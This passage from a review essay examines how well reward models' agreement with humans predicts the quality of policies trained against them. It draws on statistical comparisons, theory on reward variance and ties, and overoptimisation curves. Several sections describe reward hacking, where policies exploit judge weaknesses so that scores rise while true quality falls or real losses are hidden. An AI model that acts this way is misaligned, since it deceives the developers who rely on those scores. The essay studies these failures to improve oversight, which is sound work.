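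A judge's performance in its weakest areas predicted the trained model's results better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues divided the prompts into categories such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and the correlation peaked at 0.80 when they gave most weight to each judge's worst categories. They explain this by arguing that a model can exploit any area where its judge is weak. This is plausible, but they found the peak by searching over many combinations of measures and weights with only nine judges, so some of the gain may be luck.

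Style also accounts for part of the relationship. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, the correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with accuracy on questions with checkable answers did not change. On the hard prompts, a baseline that favours longer answers agreed with people 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine judges.

The first version of RewardBench, the standard test of reward models at the time, did worse than any of these measures. Among these nine judges, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce less popular policies. One likely reason is that Frick and colleagues chose judges for their high RewardBench scores, so the scores differed little. Developers may also have tuned their judges to the benchmark. In support of this, *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new benchmarks are less closely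 related for other developers' judges than for the judges its own researchers trained.

Wen and colleagues compared how well a judge's accuracy on different kinds of test prompts predicted the trained model's results. With best-of-N, accuracy on coding prompts best predicted results on coding prompts, and the same was true of mathematics. With PPO this pattern mostly disappeared. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on safety prompts predicted results on ordinary chat (0.61) better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.35). Wen and colleagues think this happened because PPO changes one shared model, so what it learns from one kind of prompt affects its answers to others.

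In another test, GPT-4o rewrote some of the test prompts so that they no longer matched the prompts used to evaluate the policy. The PPO correlation weakened steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew. The best-of-N correlation was less sensitive to the rewriting, at least when it kept the meaning. This gives developers a reason to build test sets from the prompts their policy will face.

Testing a judge on answers from the model it will train didn't reliably improve predictions of the trained model's alignment. It raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64. The answers came from the model before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether answers collected during training would be more useful.

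The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more. The most useful pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further toward high-scoring answers, where the judge must be reliable.

Labelling five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. But ranking five answers takes more labelling than comparing two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed, the extra answers still helped with best-of-N, though the returns diminished quickly, and they gave no significant advantage with PPO.

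### Two smaller studies

Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that moderately accurate judges train better policies than the most accurate ones (*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, 2024). They trained three sizes of T5, a family of language models that are tiny by current standards, to answer factual questions. Separate judges scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. To vary accuracy, the researchers saved each judge at different points in its training, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a judge below the top of its accuracy range.

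The best policy came from a judge other than the most accurate one. The researchers suggest that the most accurate judges lead to overfitting, but chance is a simpler explanation. With ten judges, this result would occur 90% of the time if accuracy made no difference. The researchers don't report a correlation between judge accuracy and policy quality, which would have been a better test than looking only at which judge produced the best policy.

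The outcome measure is weak too. Chen and colleagues graded the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were barely higher than those of the best training judges. Grading errors could therefore determine which policy appears best. The study suggests that the last few points of accuracy may matter little, which fits the flat stretch in the PPO runs, but it is poor evidence that extra accuracy does harm. The researchers note that they used only one dataset and one type of reward model, and that larger policies might behave differently.

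*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on preferences that differ from one user to another. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a rubric describing what a particular user wants. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another of similar general quality that ignored it, and human annotators checked both. The judges had to pick the answer that followed the rubric without seeing the rubric or the user's history.

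Ma and colleagues used six of these judges with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger language model scored the results against the users' rubrics. The rank correlation between the judges' accuracy on their benchmark and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for an existing benchmark. They conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a judge will steer a policy.

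Six judges are too few to support that conclusion, because a rank correlation among six has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The most accurate judge trained the best policy, but the least accurate, which was right 54% of the time on average, trained the second best. If we use the scores themselves instead of their ranks, the correlations become negative (−0.27 for best-of-16 and −0.34 for PPO).

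Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that they measured each judge's accuracy on about a thousand questions per subject area. Using more questions makes each accuracy figure more precise but doesn't increase the number of judges. The training was also unstable. Two of the six PPO policies scored worse than the untrained model, and a third scored 0.36 in one subject area and 0.02 in another.

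### The studies side by side

The table below treats each judge as an independent data point and uses Fisher's transformation to calculate the 95% confidence intervals. The PPO figures for *RewardBench 2* come from that paper's 17 published results.

| Study and method | Judges | True endpoint | Correlation | R² | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2*, best-of-16 | 113 | task benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
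| *RewardBench 2*, PPO | 17 | task benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | human votes | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-1,280 | 10 | another judge's score | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | another judge's score | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Ma and colleagues, best-of-16 | 6 | another model's score | 0.26 (ranks) | – | −0.70 to 0.88 |
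| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | another model's score | 0.37 (ranks) | – | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues, PPO | checkpoints | other judges' scores | not reported | – | – |

All of these results are "unclear" by IQWiG's 2011 thresholds for medical surrogates. The best-of-16 result in *RewardBench 2* comes closest to "valid", which requires the lower confidence limit of the correlation to be at least 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.82, and reaching 0.85 at the same correlation would take about 650 judges.

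The results look better by looser standards. An R² of 0.76 is "very good" on the scale from the lung cancer analysis, and it is above the minimum of 0.6 used in the review of progression-free survival. The results for human votes (0.59) and for Wen and colleagues' best-of-N (0.57) are just below that minimum.

The uncertainty is greater than these intervals indicate because the judges within each study are related. Wen and colleagues made all ten of theirs from the same model and data. Six of Frick and colleagues' nine judges form three pairs, each from one developer, and Ma and colleagues' six belong to two families. Many of the judges in *RewardBench 2* were built from a few base models and two collections of preference data. Related judges tend to share strengths and flaws, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Counting Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations as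 90 data points would understate the uncertainty even more, shrinking the best-of-N interval to 0.64 to 0.83.

### The case for relying on agreement

Measuring agreement is a good way to identify bad judges. In the PPO runs, every matched judge with an accuracy of at least 49.8 trained a better policy than any judge with flipped preferences. A developer who rejects judges with very low accuracy will avoid some very poor policies, and measuring accuracy requires a test set rather than a training run.

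For best-of-N, the evidence is strong even by medical standards. *RewardBench 2* found a correlation of 0.87, and few of the surrogate endpoints used to approve cancer drugs in the US have one as high. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 in a very different set-up.

The training correlations may also understate how useful agreement is. Measurement noise lowers them, and so does studying only good judges, as Frick and colleagues did. Even so, their two most accurate judges trained the two policies that people liked best. The flat stretch in the PPO runs is arguably good news too, because if any matched judge above a modest level of accuracy works about equally well, developers don't need the last few points of accuracy.

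### The case against

Developers usually choose among several decent judges, and agreement with humans is least informative for that choice. In *RewardBench 2*, raising judge accuracy from 49.8 to 68.5 made no visible difference to PPO policies. Judges with still higher accuracy but a different lineage led to worse policies. One of the judges trained on flipped preferences had an accuracy of only 41.4, but the policy trained with it scored 56.4. None of the three judges built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to a higher score, although their accuracies were around 70 or higher.

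Agreement is also a poor predictor of whether training will help at all. Policies trained with four of Frick and colleagues' nine judges did no better than the starting model. One of those four judges, Skywork Llama 8B, had the third-highest accuracy on hard prompts.

The choice of outcome measure is a larger problem for anyone interested in alignment. One of the five studies used human preference as the true endpoint, three used another model's score, and one used task benchmarks. Even including Lee and colleagues' comparison of labelling prompts, the evidence from human raters covers only a handful of judges and mostly concerns which answers people like.

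None of the five studies counted how often the trained policies behaved unsafely. Wen and colleagues came closest by reporting results for safety prompts separately. On those prompts, the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.69 for best-of-N and 0.53 for PPO. But the outcome was the score from a gold judge that had the same base model and most of the same training labels as the judges under test. If all these judges overlooked the same kind of harmful answer, a policy could produce it without lowering either correlation.

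## Why judges with the same accuracy train different models

In several of the training experiments, judges with nearly equal accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. A simple model of a judge's mistakes helps explain why by specifying the conditions under which accuracy alone would determine a policy's quality. Real judges violate those conditions in several ways.

### When accuracy settles the outcome

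Suppose the judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus random noise. Quality and noise both follow normal distributions, and the noise is unrelated to anything about the answer. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality. Then:

ρ² = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

To find the accuracy, take two answers. The judge ranks them correctly if the gap between their scores has the same sign as the gap between their qualities. These two gaps also have correlation ρ, so after rescaling we can write the quality gap as X and the score gap as ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Now plot (X, Y) as a point on a plane, where every direction from the origin is equally likely. The quality gap changes sign across one line through the origin, the score gap changes sign across another, and the angle between the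 lines is arccos ρ. The judge is wrong when the point lands in one of the two wedges between the lines, which together fill a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. So:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The same ρ determines how much of an apparent improvement is real. If an answer scores s points above average, its expected quality is only ρ²s points above average, and the rest of that margin is noise. So when selection raises the judge's score by one point, true quality rises by ρ² points on average. For best-of-N, the true gain is ρ times what a perfect judge would have achieved.

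| Accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real (ρ²) | Best-of-N gain relative to a perfect judge (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If judges worked like this, two judges with the same accuracy would be interchangeable, and a higher score would always mean higher expected quality.

Wen and colleagues solved this model numerically and compared the resulting curve with their best-of-N results. Results for some pairs of judges were far from the curve. Pairs with similar accuracy also behaved differently under heavier selection. As selection increased, true quality hardly fell when the gold judge was the one trained on unaltered labels, but it fell noticeably with nearly every substitute judge when the gold judge was the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so the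 judges' errors must have had some structure.

### The size of the gaps between scores

Accuracy depends only on how a judge ranks answers, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between their scores. A judge that gave every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.49 would be perfectly accurate, but the policy would learn very slowly from it.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the policy writes to a prompt. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. It depends on the policy as well as the judge, because only answers the policy is likely to write affect it much.

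Their first theorem gives a minimum training time for a fixed improvement, whether in the judge's score or in true quality. This minimum is proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum ten times as long. Each training step raises an answer's probability according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If all the likely answers score about the same, the steps are tiny, and the proof shows that they can't grow quickly.

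Two further theorems follow from this. First, a perfectly accurate judge can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while a judge that is wrong about nearly every pair can improve it quickly by giving one good answer a far higher score than any other. Second, the best judge can differ between policies. If a policy almost never writes the answers a judge scores highly, the judge's scores for that policy's answers have almost no variance. These two results assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and all three theorems assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate.

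To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with each of six judges. ArmoRM, one of the nine judges in the study by Frick and colleagues, served as the gold judge. They trained five of the judges on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy rather than other models. They made the sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the judges' scores on a common overall scale.

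| Share of the judge's training pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None (compressed gold scores) | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate judge improved the policy more slowly than judges that were about 65% accurate on the policy's answers. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect judges worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true gain, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

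With only six judges, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.98 for variance and −0.89 to 0.69 for accuracy. Among the five trained judges, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers also fell together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. The compressed judge is better evidence because it ranks every pair correctly, so ranking errors can't explain why the policy trained with it improved slowly.

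A judge that improves a model slowly may still be a good one. Razin and colleagues trained for only six passes, and they note that with longer training on an imperfect judge, true quality levels off sooner and may fall. Models trained with the more accurate judges also usually reached a given quality while moving less from the starting model. The spacing of scores doesn't matter for best-of-N, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal there.

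High reward variance isn't enough either. Another experiment used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but true quality did not rise to match because the judge was inaccurate. The best judge differed from policy to policy. This may partly explain why judges with a different lineage from the policy trained worse policies in *RewardBench 2*, although nobody measured reward variance there.

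### Tied scores

GRPO should be less sensitive to compressed scores because it standardises them within each group. But when every answer in a group has the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

This happens often with prompted judges that use a rubric. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. With a handful of yes/no criteria, only a few scores are possible.

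*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures tied scores in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical scores. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all the scores are identical. Suppose six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six tied answers form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the tie rate is 54%, but the group isn't uniform, so the policy can still learn from it.

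The researchers compared true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They used two policies and two judges in both medicine and science, for a total of eight training settings, each with two test sets. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, because a result at least this good would occur 23% of the time if each comparison were a coin flip.

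With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons but lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings. A developer who chose between the two formats by accuracy would usually have picked the one that trained the worse policy. The differences between policies were mostly small. On one medical benchmark, for example, the scores were 0.158 and 0.164. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, not with people.

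Fewer ties may be only part of the explanation, because the judge also scored the same answer more consistently across repeated ratings. Another change to the judge's instructions, asking for the verdict before the critique, gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons with two alternatives, but it didn't consistently reduce ties.

Developers can also create ties when they try to save money by asking the judge to check all the criteria in a single call instead of making one call per criterion. This raised the uniformity rate in all eight settings and lowered accuracy in seven. The single-call method still gave the better policy in 6 of 16 comparisons.

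### Where the errors fall

A judge's accuracy also depends on which answers it compares. Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1. On a benchmark with answers from many different models, true quality might have a standard deviation of 2. Among one policy's answers to one prompt, it might be 0.5. By the formula above, this judge would rank 85% of the benchmark pairs correctly but only 65% of the policy's own pairs. About 80% of the apparent gain would be real on the benchmark, but only 20% in training.

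That shift would lower every judge's accuracy without changing which judge is best. The order changes when judges make mistakes on different kinds of answers, as they did in the Pythia experiment. The judge trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate of the five on such answers (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). The judge trained only on the policy's answers showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51 with the true gain. Razin and colleagues found that judges with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises while true quality gets worse.

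This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that testing judges on the starting model's own answers did not reliably improve predictions. The difference may come from how each team made its judges. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which probably spread the errors fairly evenly over all kinds of answers, so the choice of test answers mattered less. Razin and colleagues trained different judges on different kinds of answers. Judges from different developers also have different training data, so they are probably more like Razin and colleagues' judges.

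### Harmless and helpful errors

Even among the policy's own answers, some errors matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which ones by following the probability of each answer during training. In the simplest version of their model, where answers have nothing in common with one another, training pushes an answer's probability up or down according to:

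push = (probability of the answer) × (its score − the policy's average score)

Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If the judge gives an answer a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, the answer won't become more common. If the policy almost never writes an answer, a wrong score for it has almost no effect, but how rare the answer must be for this to hold increases exponentially with the length of training.

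Some of a judge's errors help training. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible answers. The best answer has a true quality of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad ones each have a quality of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The table shows the first push on each answer from an accurate judge and from a judge that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1.

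| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Push from the accurate judge | Push from the mistaken judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Three bad answers, in total | 45% | −1 | −0.45 | −0.045 |

With the accurate judge, the push toward the mediocre answer is eight times as strong as toward the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time. Its average score is then close to 0.8, so little push remains in any direction and progress stalls. With the mistaken judge, the policy moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. But if the two answers are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one, and the delay may disappear.

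The same mechanism makes some errors more harmful than they appear. If a bad answer is common and the judge gives it a middling score, the policy can stall on that answer, even though the judge still ranks the best answer first.

Shang and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start and the reward gave half credit for following just one, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Giving credit only for following both could fix this, but in that setting it worked in only about half of the runs.

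They also turned the theory into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It is the same as ordinary accuracy, except that it doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small policies on each of 13 reward models, three times each, for 156 runs in total. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlations with that gain were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

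Accuracy on the *RewardBench 2* test set was a worse predictor. Its correlation with the true gain was negative for all four policies, although *RewardBench 2* reported a strong positive correlation for best-of-N. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the gain better. Wen and colleagues similarly found that rewriting test prompts weakened the correlation for PPO.

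Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The policies had at most about 3 billion parameters, and training was short and gentle. With 13 judges, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8. The gold judge was again ArmoRM, which often disagrees with human voters. However, Shang and colleagues saw similar trends when they repeated parts of the experiment with a different gold judge, and with a GPT model comparing the answers.

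### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also pick the better answer for a bad reason. This is easier in judging than in most other tasks because there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models very rarely reach a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning, but often give a correct verdict with a flawed critique.

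*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says they froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical and slightly scolding. People prefer the first for its empathy. A judge that prefers it for its bullet points is still marked correct, but a policy trained on that judge will learn to write bullet points.

Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the scores each judge gave its policy rose throughout training. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

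The two judges differed much more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation, and counted how often the judge reached the correct verdict but missed the decisive reason. On the benchmark with human-written comments, RRM-32B missed it in 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B in 40%. RRM-32B also missed it more often on the other two benchmarks (37% against 20%, and 62% against 37%).

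They then defined a fidelity score as the share of items on which the judge gives both the right verdict and the right reason. They compared how well this score and ordinary accuracy predicted the trained policies' average benchmark results. The published figures are consistent with seven policies, six of which have individually listed results. The last two columns give the correlations for those six, excluding the policy that collapsed.

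| Test set for the judge | Accuracy, seven policies | Fidelity, seven policies | Accuracy, six policies | Fidelity, six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

When all seven policies are included, fidelity looks far better than accuracy. Without RRM-32B, fidelity is still ahead on every test set, but accuracy also does reasonably well, so most of the contrast comes from that one judge. RRM-32B is important because fidelity predicted the collapse and accuracy didn't, but one collapse can't show how reliably fidelity would predict another. The other six judges also come from only two starting models.

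Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40% to 47%. Rewarding the judge only when both verdict and reason were right cut that share to 29% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 61.7 on the benchmarks, against 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

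In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a different measure. They broke people's written reasons into separate points, asked each judge for its five main reasons, and counted how many of the human points it recovered. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only around 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human points. In one example, people preferred a set of adverts partly because the other set broke a 100-character limit. o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini relied on a heading in the better set that said its adverts were under the limit.

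The evidence on trained policies is thinner because it covers only two judges and includes no correlation. The policy whose judge had learned from both verdicts and reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the policy whose judge had learned from verdicts alone. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge trained on reasons was also about four points more accurate on average across two benchmarks, so we can't tell whether better reasons or better verdicts produced the higher scores.

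All these checks test the reasons a judge writes down, which may not be what produced its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began giving verdicts that contradicted them. In the experiment on the order of verdict and critique, the best policies most often came from judges that gave the verdict first, so the critique could not have influenced it.

### What to measure besides agreement

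Most of these properties are cheaper to measure than a training run, though some need new human labels.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, tie rate and uniformity rate | a judge that gives the policy little to learn from | several answers per prompt from the policy, and the judge's scores for them; no human labels |
| Harm-aware accuracy | whether the judge's errors are of a kind that matters in training | the same sampled answers, plus an existing set of labelled pairs |
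| On-policy accuracy | errors on the answers the policy actually writes | new human labels, repeated as the policy changes |
| Rationale check | correct verdicts that rest on superficial features | reference reasons and a strong model to compare them; works only for judges that explain themselves |

The measures in the first row are the obvious place to start. Shang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts to estimate each policy's average score, and the same 5,000 answers would be enough to estimate the variance and the tie rate for every candidate judge. If the uniformity rate is high, the developer can easily switch from yes/no verdicts to ratings or add criteria to the rubric. Harm-aware accuracy takes little more effort to measure, but its improvement over ordinary accuracy has been modest so far.

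Measuring on-policy accuracy takes more work because people have to label the policy's answers. If a judge is about 65% accurate, 1,000 labelled pairs give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The same pairs can be used to test every candidate judge, which also makes the estimated differences between judges more precise.

The cost of a rationale check depends on who writes the reference reasons. Wang and colleagues argue that labellers who already explain their choices need only list their reasons separately, but acknowledge that the method is hard to scale because it needs high-quality human annotation. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of their references, which is cheaper but makes the result depend on the kind of reasons that model writes. Gemini 3 Pro also compared the judges' reasons with the references, and it had the highest fidelity score of any judge on two of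 the three test sets. The only human check of its comparisons covered 53 items.

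## How training pressure changes what agreement predicts

A judge's agreement with humans, measured before training, can be accurate at the start of a run but not by the end, because the policy's answers change during training.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of this effect. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a policy against each small judge, that judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose at first and later fell.

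They measured the policy's distance from the starting model as d = √KL, using the KL divergence from the training objective. For best-of-N, KL depends only on the number of answers and equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4. Two formulas fitted the gain in the gold judge's score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

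The coefficient α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, this is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the gain is 1.25. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. In practice, the number of answers needed limits how much damage best-of-N can do.

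For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is βd. Suppose α is 1 for two judges, while β is 0.40 for judge A and 0.35 for judge B:

| KL from the starting model | Gain with judge A | Gain with judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 (A's peak) | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 (B's peak) | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 148 | 0 | 1.52 |

The two judges are almost equally good for a short run, but after a long run, A's policy has lost its whole gain and B's has kept most of it. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with real judges, where larger judges had a smaller β in reinforcement learning but nearly the same α. So a short trial run could easily fail to reveal a difference that matters later.

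These results somewhat support testing judges on held-out labels. Judges with the same error on held-out pairs seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whether that error came from their size or from the amount of training data. The researchers call this evidence weak. Their judges also all had the same design and learned from the same source of labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes.

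Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to policies producing answers outside the range the judge learned from, since independent noise in the scores can't make quality fall. For example, longer answers may be better within that range, so the judge keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in their experiments. It acted like early stopping, since the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. Retraining the judge on fresh labels should help more. If a developer does this at k evenly spaced stages, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. At judge A's peak, four stages would add 2.5 to the original 1.8. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each stage add up to d.

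The same curve appears with DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results well, with GPT-4's preferences as the outcome measure.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model of training:

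gain ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of labelled comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. Ten times as many labels increase the useful KL by only about 2.3, so making longer training safe this way takes many more labels. Curves of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge. But those experiments used best-of-N and a similar reweighting of answers, which may not behave like reinforcement learning.

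### When a judge's errors differ between old and new outputs

For a judge that passes or fails each output, a short formula shows what happens when its error rates change. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, adapts it from the statistics of measurement error:

measured change = J × (true change) + p × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (change in false acceptance)

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs the judge passes, specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails, and false acceptance is the share of bad outputs it passes. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the old outputs, and p is the share of new outputs that are good.

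The formula accounts for Schultzberg's example of a better policy that gets a lower score. Sensitivity was 0.90 and specificity 0.95, so J is 0.85. The real gain was 2 points, to 65% good outputs, and sensitivity fell by 3 points:

0.85 × 2.0 + 0.65 × (−3) = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25 points

The real gain raises the judge's score by only 1.70 points, and the judge's lost sensitivity lowers it by more than that. The judge's agreement with the truth falls only slightly, from 91.9% on the old outputs to 89.8% on the new ones.

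The same mechanism can hide a real loss. Suppose the share of good outputs falls from 65% to 60%, while false acceptance rises from 5% to 20% because the new policy's mistakes are more convincing:

0.85 × (−5) + 0.40 × 15 = −4.25 + 6.00 = +1.75 points

The developer sees a 1.75-point improvement, but the policy has become 5 points worse. The judge still agrees with humans on 86% of the new outputs, a rate many developers would accept.

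Training makes hidden losses especially likely because it rewards bad outputs that the judge accepts and discourages good outputs that it rejects. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this in a setting where a program could calculate the true reward exactly. Across four deliberately damaged judges, as the judge's error increased, harm to the policy rose 2.3 times as steeply when the judge leaned toward accepting outputs as when it leaned toward rejecting them. Two judges with the same agreement could therefore pose quite different risks.

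A judge's error rates can shift even when no model is trained against it. Li had three judges assess 20 upgrades of coding agents on 250 software issues, and compared their verdicts with the results of running the code's tests. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and upgrade, the judge's errors differed detectably between the old and new versions of the agent. Judges also accepted failed fixes more often when the fixes came from more capable agents. This is worrying for training, which is supposed to make the policy more capable.

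Correcting for the judge's known error rates doesn't necessarily help. The usual correction divides by J, which also magnifies the error caused by changes in those rates. In Schultzberg's example, it turns a measured loss of 0.25 points into a loss of 0.29. When Li corrected the judges with error rates from the older agents, the typical error in a comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because the division also magnifies sampling noise. Simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) showed that one shared correction can be worse than none when the judge is much better at assessing one model than the other.

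### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues trained judges to match the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies on them for up to 1,200 steps. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic that treats a near miss on the 0–9 scale as a smaller error than a wide one. The test set had 738 examples, with answers written by models other than the policies. This table shows alpha multiplied by 100 and describes the policy's score from the gold judge:

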